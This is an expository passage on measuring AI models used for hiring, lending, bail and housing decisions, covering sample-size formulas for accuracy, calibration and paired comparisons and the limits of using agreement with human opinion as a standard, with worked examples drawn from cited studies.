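In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested a different use of AI interviews at micro1, the recruitment platform whose records were discussed earlier. For their first experiment, they advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. They then randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score, and recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview.

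The recruiters chose 140 finalists. A hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed them, and 46% of those chosen with the AI report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Each recruiter worked in only one group, so if there were few recruiters, some of the difference could be due to one group having more skilled recruiters.

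The second experiment tested the whole hiring process. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job either to ordinary screening or to a process that began with an AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 from the AI group and 12 from the ordinary screening group, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. Despite the large number of applicants, the result depends on seven more finalists passing and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

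This experiment can't show how much of any gain came from the report. The AI group was almost three times as large, so recruiters had more people to choose from. In one simulation, this alone raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. Only about a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it, and they may have been more interested in finding a job. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the interview but failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it.

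The AI interview may also help by checking claims on résumés. In the second experiment, 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill for which the AI gave them the lowest rating. An outside software developer reviewed 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings and agreed with the AI on 96% of judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill. This agreement makes it more plausible that the AI's reports contained useful information.

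Both experiments, however, measured a hiring manager's opinion after an interview, not retention or performance. The voice-agent trial is therefore better evidence on hiring outcomes, though its follow-up was short.

Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on AI interviews for each hour recruiters saved. A long interview may also drive away people the employer would have wanted. Aka and colleagues cite another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the effect was strongest among women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer that measured only how well its finalists did would not notice this loss.

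## How many cases a test needs

The Dane County bail trial covered 1,891 cases and could still have missed a useful effect. The number of cases a test needs depends on the question and on the smallest difference that would matter, so a tester should calculate it before collecting any cases. Most of the standard statistical formulas for this require only a guess at the result and an acceptable margin of error.

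### One accuracy figure

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model is right, and scores each case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true accuracy is p, the scores have a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores then has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of tests, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. Setting that margin equal to d and solving for n gives

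n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

If the tester expects an accuracy of about 80%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 cases. Measuring it to within 1 point takes nine times as many, about 6,150, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases.

This method is unreliable in small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the tester could be certain that the model never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

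A better choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is now the observed accuracy. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%. For 19 out of 20, it is 76% to 99%, while the usual formula gives an impossible upper limit of 105%.

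### Rare outcomes

In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, the model's accuracy of 87% has a margin of error of 2.1 points. The model also correctly predicted 60 of the 100 defaults, and that 60% has a wider margin of 9.6 points because it is based only on the 100 loans that defaulted.

The formula is the same as before, but n now counts defaults. If a tester expects a model to catch 70% of defaults and wants to know that figure to within 5 points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 defaults. At a default rate of 8%, that means about 4,040 loans. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives similar formulas for other measures that depend on a threshold. It generally suggests an interval no more than 10 points wide, or a margin of 5 points.

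For precision, the number that matters is how many cases the model flags, and a very selective model may flag only a handful even in a large test. VCBench, the benchmark of 9,000 startup founders described earlier, is an example. Mahesh and colleagues cite it as showing that GPT-5 had a precision of 59% and an F0.5 of 16.2%. F0.5 is calculated from precision P and recall R, the share of successful founders the model found:

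F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Solving for R with the two published figures gives a recall of about 4%. VCBench has 810 successful founders, so GPT-5 would have found about 34 of them by flagging about 57 people. The 95% interval for its precision would be 47% to 71%.

Chen and colleagues report a precision of 53.7% for GPT-5 and 59.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Mahesh and colleagues report this differently, perhaps because they confused the two models or used a different version of the results. Readers can work out the exact counts from the results Chen and colleagues list for six equal parts of the data. The table also includes a conventional model from Ihlamur's *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), which gives the model's counts for a separate test on 4,500 of the founders.

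| Model | Founders flagged | Of these, successful | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | 57% | 42% to 71% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 55% | 43% to 66% |
| Ihlamur's model | 224 | 73 | 33% | 27% to 39% |
| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 29% | 25% to 34% |

These precisions differ slightly from the published ones, which are averages over parts of the data. The counts are good evidence that GPT-5 was more precise than GPT-4o, but not that DeepSeek-V3 was more precise than GPT-5.

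A tester would need about 381 flagged founders to measure GPT-5's precision to within 5 percentage points. At the rate GPT-5 flagged people, that would take about 54,000 profiles. Chen and colleagues estimate that the population they sampled contained only about 45,000 startups, so the data for such a test may not exist. A tester could instead ask the model to score every founder and measure how well it ranks them, which uses all the cases.

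### Ranking and calibration

The precision of an AUC depends on the numbers of cases with and without the outcome. Whittle and colleagues give this formula for its standard error, where C is the AUC, N is the number of cases and φ is the base rate:

The number of cases a test needs depends on how precisely it must estimate the C-statistic, the probability that the AI scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome above one without it. The standard error of that estimate is approximately SE = √{C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / [N²φ(1 − φ)]}, where C is the expected C-statistic, N is the number of cases, and φ is the proportion of cases with the outcome.

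With 200 defaults, 800 repaid loans and an AUC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.0205 and the margin of error is about 0.04. Halving that margin takes about 800 defaults and 3,200 repaid loans.

If LLM calls are expensive but past loans are plentiful, the tester can include extra defaulters, as in the JevRisk test. With an 8% default rate, a random sample of 1,000 loans would give a margin of error of about 0.06, while a sample of 500 defaulted and 500 repaid loans would give about 0.03. The extra defaulters change accuracy, precision and calibration, so the tester has to reweight the cases to the real default rate before reporting those measures.

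Calibration often needs more cases than ranking does. Medical researchers have studied this closely, because hospitals need to check a published risk model on new patients before relying on it. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots. With about 100 patients who had the outcome, the confidence interval for the AUC, which measures ranking, was only 0.09 wide on average. The interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide, and it was still 0.33 wide with about 200 such patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With an interval that wide, a tester could easily be unsure whether they are.

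Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number of cases needed for each performance measure and using the largest. For a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, they calculate that measuring the AUC well enough takes 347 patients, while the calibration slope takes 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. They also simulated tests with only 100 patients, using a model whose probabilities were exactly right. For patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the tests' estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

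Riley and colleagues say that a test should, at a minimum, be precise near any decision threshold. The bank in the earlier example refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 9.1%. To measure the default rate of borrowers with scores near 9.1% to within 2 percentage points, it needs about 790 such borrowers (3.84 × 0.091 × 0.909 / 0.0004). If a tenth of its loans have scores in that range, it needs about 7,900 loans in total.

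The bank may also want to know whether the model predicts the right total number of defaults. For this, Whittle and colleagues use

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of observed defaults divided by predicted defaults. For a margin of about 10% and a default rate of 8%, SE is 0.051 and the test needs about 4,420 loans. If the bank will adopt a model only when its AUC exceeds some target, it can use the method in Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, which gives the number of cases needed to detect a difference from a target value.

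### Two decision-makers on the same cases

Having a model and loan officers judge the same applications keeps the comparison fair and usually reduces the number of cases needed, because applications that are hard for everyone affect both equally.

In the earlier example, the model was right on 870 of 1,000 applications and the officers on 840. Suppose their answers overlapped like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
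|---|---|---|
| Officers right | 785 | 55 |
| Officers wrong | 85 | 75 |

Only the 140 discordant cases, where one side was right and the other wrong, help show which is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, each discordant case would be like a coin toss, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard error of √140, or about 11.8. The actual gap of 30 is 2.5 times that, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that runs this calculation, known as McNemar's test, and switches to an exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant cases.

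If the model and the officers had made none of the same mistakes, 290 cases would have been discordant. The gap of 30 would then be 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. So a reader who knows only the two accuracies can't tell whether the difference is significant.

To plan such a test, the tester also has to choose its power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It will clear that bar 80% of the time if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Let D be the share of discordant cases and δ the true difference in accuracy. The standard error is √((D − δ²)/n), so

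n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ².

If one side is right 83% of the time and the other 80%, and 20% of cases are discordant, the test needs about 1,740 shared cases. With 10% discordant, it needs only about 860. If each side judged separate cases, the formula would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

for each group, or about 2,600 cases per group and 5,250 in total. Sharing cases gives no advantage beyond halving the total if the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, because about 30% of cases are then discordant and the test needs about 2,600 shared cases.

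The same reasoning works for money, but a test large enough to compare accuracy can be far too small to show which side makes more money. The officers were less accurate than the model but earned the bank 30,000 more, because they caught more defaults. Suppose the 140 discordant cases include 25 defaulters whom only the officers refused and 15 whom only the model refused. Each of these 40 cases shifts the comparison by 5,000, while each of the other 100 shifts it by 500. The standard error of the total is about 32,000, so the officers' advantage could easily be luck. Detecting an average advantage of 30 per application with 80% power would take about 8,900 applications.

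### Repeated answers from an LLM

An LLM may give different answers when asked about the same case twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that allows for this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²A/KA + σ²B/KB) / δ².

Here ω² measures how much the difference between the models' average scores varies from case to case. For model A, σ²A is the average variance of its scores across repeated answers to the same case, and KA is the number of answers per case. The terms for model B are defined the same way.

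Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and the other variances to zero. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. The example has an error, since its assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, which requires only 727 questions. But even 1,000 is too few for many tests of decisions. When each model gives one answer per case and is simply right or wrong, the whole bracket equals D − δ². In the example with 20% discordant cases, this is about 0.2, which is why the test needed 1,740 cases.

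Collecting more answers per case reduces only the part of the error that comes from the LLM's inconsistency. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even with unlimited answers, the figure would be about 6.6 points, and lowering it further would require more questions.

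*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that inconsistency between a model's answers to the same question was typically a larger source of error than the choice of questions, so repeating questions was very useful. The benefit is probably smaller for loans and bail. Whether a borrower repays, unlike the answer to a maths problem, depends partly on luck, and every answer about that borrower is scored against the same outcome.

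A tester who treats ten answers on each of 500 loans as 5,000 separate loans could report a standard error up to 3.2 times too small. The tester should average the ten scores for each loan, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. Taking a majority vote of the ten answers instead can change the model's accuracy, so it makes sense only if the bank will also decide by vote. For a similar reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make the results less noisy.

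### Comparing groups of people

A test that is large enough overall may be much too small to compare groups. Suppose a model catches 70% of defaulters in general but only 65% of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of borrowers, and 8% of each group default. Different people are in each group, so the tester can't pair the cases. If m is the number of defaulters from the minority, there are 9m others, and the test has 80% power when

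(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35/m + 0.70 × 0.30/9m) = 0.05².

This gives an m of about 790, which requires about 98,000 loans if the tester samples borrowers at random. Including extra borrowers from the minority would greatly reduce that number. A small test that finds no significant difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

Differences in accuracy can be even smaller. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) reports accuracy gaps of 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points between white and Black people in four models that predict reoffending. When accuracy is near 72%, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 32,000 people in each group. Joshi reports using 250,000 records, but the significance tests treat 250 rounds of training on largely the same data as independent, so they may overstate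 how certain the gaps are.

A tester may also want to know whether a model's advantage over the loan officers is larger for one group than for another. If the two groups are the same size, detecting a 3-point difference in that advantage takes four times as many cases as detecting a 3-point advantage overall. The test would then need about 6,900 cases instead of 1,740.

### Comparing many models

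Each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. If a tester makes 20 unrelated comparisons between equally good models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

Nine models make 36 pairs. The simplest correction divides 5% by 36 and requires each comparison to meet that stricter level. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.20 and the 1,740 shared cases to about 3,600. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It divides 5% by 36 for the comparison with the strongest evidence, by 35 for the next, and so on until a comparison fails.

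Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores for nine LLMs from 2024 or earlier on a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the models' individual answers were not public. A paired test might have found more real differences.

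Trying many versions of one model raises a similar problem, because the version with the best score probably got it partly by luck. Ihlamur ran more than 120 experiments on half of the VCBench profiles. The final model had an F0.5 of 30.3% on 900 of those profiles, where it flagged only 54 founders. On the other 4,500 profiles, which the organisers had kept private, it had an F0.5 of 28.1%. The drop is small and could be chance, but the second figure is more reliable. A tester should set aside enough cases for a final test and use them only once.

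### Cases from the same employer or judge

The formulas so far assume that cases are independent. Applicants to one employer are not, because a model that misunderstands what the employer wants may misjudge many of them. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per employer and ρ is the correlation between scores for two cases from the same employer. Suppose ρ is 0.05. With 100 applicants from each of 20 employers, the design effect is 5.95, so the 2,000 applicants are worth only about 340 independent ones. With 10 applicants from each of 200 employers, they are worth about 1,380. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add employers before adding applicants per employer.

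*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect in tests of LLMs on maths and coding. When 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set of problems to another. When they came from 10 templates, with 10 versions of each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

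The value of ρ depends on the material. Qiu found a typical value of about 0.74 for versions of the same maths problem but only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project. Values for employers or judges could be anywhere in between, or lower, so a tester should estimate ρ from earlier data. When a test compares two models on the same cases, ρ should be the correlation between the differences in their scores, which may be smaller.

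A tester who already has the data can calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for related cases. On one reading test, Miller found that these were three times as large as ordinary ones. But the method needs many clusters, or groups of related cases. In Qiu's coding test, a similar correction worked poorly with tasks from two projects and failed completely with tasks from one, because data from a single project can't show how much projects differ. For the same reason, more cases from Dane County would give a more precise estimate of the risk tool's effect on decisions there, but wouldn't show how that effect varies between courts.

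### Refused applicants

More cases can make up for outcomes that are missing by chance. If 5% of the patients in Riley and colleagues' example had missing data, the hospital could recruit 999 patients instead of 949. A larger file doesn't solve the problem of refused applicants, because it would still lack their outcomes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the model's default rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. With 100,000 applicants and the same proportions, the tester would know the two ends of that range more precisely but would be no closer to knowing where in the range the true rate lies.

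The table lists the main calculations. All the numbers assume independent cases with known outcomes, except where the row says otherwise.

| Question | Formula | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model, if about 80%? | 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² | 683 for ±3 points; 6,150 for ±1 point |
| What share of defaults does it catch, if about 70%? | The same, counting only defaults, then divided by the base rate | 323 defaults for ±5 points, or 4,040 loans at an 8% default rate |
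| What share of its picks succeed, if about 55%? | The same, counting only picks, then divided by the share of cases picked | 381 picks for ±5 points, or 54,000 founders at GPT-5's rate |
| How well does it rank people, if the AUC is about 0.70? | Standard error of the AUC, given above | 200 defaults and 800 repaid loans for ±0.04 |
| Does it predict the right number of defaults? | (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²) | 4,420 loans for ±10% at an 8% default rate |
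| Is 83% accuracy better than 80%, on shared cases? | 2.8² × (D − δ²)/δ² | 1,740 if 20% of cases are discordant |
| Is 83% better than 80%, on separate cases? | 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ² | 2,600 per group |
| Which of nine models differ by 3 points, on shared cases? | As for two on shared cases, with 3.20 in place of 1.96 | 3,600 if 20% of cases are discordant |
| Does it catch fewer defaults in a minority group (65% against 70%)? | As for separate cases, allowing for unequal group sizes | 98,000 loans if the minority is 10% of borrowers and 8% of loans default |
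| What if cases come from the same employers? | Multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ | 5.95 times as many with 100 per employer and ρ = 0.05 |
| How would refused applicants have behaved? | None | No number of ordinary records is enough |

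## Agreement with human opinion as a different measurement

Checking whether a model agrees with people measures how closely its answers resemble those of the people asked, not how well it predicts what happens. Testers may turn to this check when outcomes are missing because it is much easier. People can give an opinion on any case, including an application the bank refused. A model can do well on this test and badly on an outcome test, or the reverse.

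### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a method for measuring opinion alignment. They compared the distribution of people's answers with the distribution of a model's answers on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from guns to personal relationships. The people's distribution is the share of respondents who chose each answer, weighted to correct for groups the poll reached too rarely or too often. To get the model's distribution, the researchers gave it each question with lettered answers and read off the probability of each letter as the next token, much as testers do with loan applications. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

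They then calculated the Wasserstein distance (WD) between the two distributions. This is the smallest amount of moving needed to turn one into the other, where each share that moves counts once for every place it moves along the scale. If a question has N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

1 − WD/(N − 1).

Opinion alignment is the average of this score over all the questions. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a poll asks how much people trust banks:

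| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| People | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The model has 20 percentage points too many on "Not too much". The rows match if 10 of those points move one place, to "A fair amount", and the other 10 move two places, to "A great deal". WD is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90.

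A model that gave each of the four answers a 25% chance would score 0.97 on this question, because people's answers are spread fairly evenly, so 0.90 is not a strong result. Spreading probability evenly may also have raised scores in the study. Ada, one of the weakest of its nine models (all from 2022 or earlier), was the closest match to each of five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. Text-davinci-003, a far more capable model trained on human feedback, scored lower with all five. It tended to give almost all the probability to one answer, such as over 99% to approval of Joe Biden.

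The sample here consists of questions and respondents. More respondents make the estimate of public opinion more precise, and more questions do the same for the average score, but neither adds evidence about whether a borrower will repay. The questions also have no wrong answers. Santurkar and colleagues call their method "a probe rather than a benchmark" and point out that a higher score can be undesirable, for instance if it comes from matching a group's racist views. Matching everyone can also be impossible, since Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion.

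### How agreement limits accuracy

If testers know how accurate people are, they can use a model's agreement with those people on individual cases to set limits on how accurate the model could be. Suppose people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether borrowers will default, and get 650 right. A model gives the same answer in 900 cases, so in those the model and the people are both right or both wrong. In the other 100, exactly one of them is right. The model therefore gets between 550 and 750 right overall, depending on how many of those 100 it gets right.

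In general, if people are right in a share a of cases and the model agrees with them in a share g, the model's accuracy lies between

|a + g − 1| and 1 − |a − g|.

To see why, let x be the share of cases in which the people are right and the model agrees. The people are right and the model disagrees in a − x of cases. In the remaining disagreements, a share of 1 − g − (a − x), only the model is right. Adding x to that share gives the model's accuracy, 2x + 1 − a − g. Because no share can be negative, x is at most the smaller of a and g, and at least the larger of 0 and a + g − 1. Putting those limits into the formula gives the two bounds.

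If people are right in 65% of cases (a = 0.65) and the model agrees with them in 90% (g = 0.90), the model's accuracy is between 55% and 75%. High agreement therefore can't show that the model is more accurate than people, but it does limit how much more accurate it can be, because the gain can't exceed the share of cases in which they disagree. A model that always agreed with people would repeat all their mistakes, just as a hiring model can learn to copy recruiters' mistakes.

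Only the disagreements affect the comparison, so if outcomes are expensive to collect, a tester could collect them for just the 100 disputed borrowers and still learn which side did better.

Opinion alignment constrains accuracy even less than agreement does, because it compares only overall distributions. If people and a model each predict that half of the borrowers will default, their distributions match perfectly, even if the model picked the half that the people did not. The model would then disagree with them about every borrower, and if they were right 65% of the time, it would be right 35% of the time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the overall distribution fit worse, so raising agreement can reduce opinion alignment.

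### Predicting rearrest

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) measured both agreement and accuracy on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each defendant had a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In an earlier study, 20 lay people recruited online had judged whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The outcomes came from arrest records, and the base rate of reoffending was 47.6%.

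The researchers gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo the same descriptions and question that the lay people had received. They took the majority vote of the 20 people as the human answer and counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a "yes".

| Comparison | Share of cases with the same answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs and lay people | 83% to 87% |
| LLMs and COMPAS | 60% to 67% |
| Lay people and COMPAS | 69% |

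The LLMs' answers were much more like the lay people's than like COMPAS's. But none of the LLMs was more accurate than the lay people, and the average gap in accuracy between the LLMs and COMPAS was less than 2 percentage points. Agreement rates could not have shown how accurate the LLMs were. If the lay people were right in 65% of cases, an LLM that agreed with them in 85% could be right in anywhere from 50% to 80%. If COMPAS was also right in 65%, an LLM that agreed with it in 63% could be right in anywhere from 28% to 98%.

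The mistakes also differed in kind, despite the high agreement. The lay people and COMPAS predicted reoffending about as often as the records showed it, while the LLMs predicted it too often. A court that relied on the LLMs' predictions could jail more people who would not have reoffended.

Mallari and colleagues then added either the lay people's judgements or the COMPAS score to the prompt. Each addition made the model agree more with the source added, and both improved its accuracy, sometimes above that of the lay people. The COMPAS score seemed to help more, but a tester who cared only about agreement with people would have chosen the lay judgements.

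These results come from LLMs released in 2024, and the human baseline is lay people, not judges. Rearrest is only a proxy for crime. The LLMs may also have seen the COMPAS file in training, because journalists published it in 2016. That would normally raise their accuracy, so it can't explain why they failed to beat the lay people.

### Deciding who gets housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with three human standards for allocating help to homeless households, and the results varied by standard.

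The first comparison was with lay people. Eight LLMs saw ten pairs of households and chose which household in each pair would get transitional housing, which comes with long-term support, and which would get an emergency shelter. When the LLMs saw only a forecast of each household's risk of needing help again, each model followed a fairly consistent rule, favouring either the higher-risk or the lower-risk household, but their choices followed no consistent rule when they saw only the facts about the households. Lay people in an earlier experiment had behaved in much the same way.

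The other comparisons used confidential questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis. The researchers could process these only on their own computers, so they used two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, to rank the households by vulnerability. The community already had two official scores for this purpose, the VI-SPDAT and the RMFS. The models' rankings had almost no relationship with either, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

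The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same households, the two rankings correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48. Under standard assumptions, a ranking's correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of its correlation with its own repeat. For DeepSeek's ranking of single adults, that limit is √0.48, or about 0.69. Its correlations with the official scores were 0.07 to 0.16, so instability alone doesn't explain how low they were.

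The third standard was what caseworkers had done. The table shows the AUC of each ranking for predicting which households received intensive housing help.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RMFS | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, two runs | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.52 and 0.54 | 0.51 and 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 7B, two runs | 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.54 and 0.51 |

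The LLMs predicted these decisions poorly, but so did the official scores, except for single adults. This is partly because allocation also depends on which housing is free that week.

None of the three standards measures who would have benefited most from housing. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that gained more from intensive help. If that is common, a model that closely followed the vulnerability scores would agree more with official policy but might prevent less homelessness. To find out, a tester would need to know which households later became homeless again and estimate what would have happened to each under the other kind of help.

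### How the form of a question changes the score

Agreement with people is also hard to measure reliably with survey questions. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models 158 of the Pew questions in different answer formats. Mistral 7B was closest to public opinion and Gemma 3 12B furthest when the models gave multiple-choice or free-text answers. The order reversed when the models rated their agreement with each answer on a scale. The researchers warn that the rating-scale scores look better partly because of how the study converts ratings into a distribution.

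They also found that only about 40% of the answer sets have a clear order, such as "A lot" to "Not at all". The Wasserstein distance depends on how many places apart two answers are, which may mean little when the answers have no clear order.

How researchers get an answer can matter even more than its format. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. It measured the average squared gap between the models' and respondents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The same gap between two countries ranged from 0.009 for the US and the UK to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

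When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and chose its words with some randomness, the gap between its answers and Americans' answers was 0.022, a typical gap between two Western countries. When it always chose the most probable word, the gap was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. A researcher could report that the model matched American values closely or hardly at all, depending on this one setting.

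Even the good score was misleading, because the model's average answers resembled those of Americans but the connections between its answers did not. People's answers to different questions tend to go together. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured how far these patterns differed between the model and Americans and found a distance of 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries.

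Newer models don't necessarily match people's answers more closely. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, asked 47 LLMs to answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, combines several measures of similarity to the real answers. In five of ten product lines, the newest model scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it never scored higher by that much in any line. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest, came last with 0.510, although part of the score varies a lot by chance. The best LLM scored 0.813, about the same as the 0.824 for a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers.

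The same study also tested 14 decision models, including Jev, as forecasters of each person's answers. The person's real answer is a recorded outcome, so a forecast can be wrong. Every decision model did worse than a forecast that ignored the person and used the frequencies of other people's answers. The facts about each employee, such as age and job, were probably of little help in predicting answers, because even a regression trained on real employees improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%.

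### Stated preferences and actual choices

A lender might ask a model about its values to predict how it will treat applicants. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that several studies have found a model's answers to such questions do not reliably predict its choices.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 LLMs to rate general statements about the advice they give, then presented them with situations based on those statements. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in situations where people were divided, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

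Some of the models' advice went against a strong human consensus. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. All ten people consulted advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. When at least 80% of people agreed, the best models chose the opposite action in up to 15% to 20% of cases for some traits. When people were evenly split, a typical model gave the same recommendation over 90% of the time, so its answers did not reflect the disagreement.

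*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely a model's stated values match its choices depends on the method used to measure them. The study tested 24 models and ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by how often each model preferred them in direct questions, and again by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the direct questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends", which removed weak preferences from the ranking. But when the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because they so often declined to choose.

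The choices in these studies were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, which is closer to a real decision, but the tasks did not involve judging applicants. A lender that wants to know whether a model penalises gaps in employment should give it matched applications with and without gaps, instead of asking it whether gaps matter.

People's stated priorities can also be unreliable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses and then rated actual responses. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. A survey of what people value may therefore be an imperfect guide to what they would accept in a particular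 case.

### Where opinion is the right standard

Human opinion is the best standard for some questions. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Medical records can help predict how long each would live with a transplant, but they can't show whether to prefer a younger patient who drinks heavily to an older one who rarely drinks, or whether it should matter that one of them has children. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) note that such decisions often have no single objectively correct answer.

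One study gave nine LLMs choices between patients that other researchers had put to people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, usually over 90% of people chose that patient, and the LLMs also chose that patient. When the considerations conflicted, most of the LLMs often disagreed with the majority of people. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Recorded outcomes could not show that these priorities were wrong, but a hospital could reasonably refuse to use a model whose priorities its patients reject.

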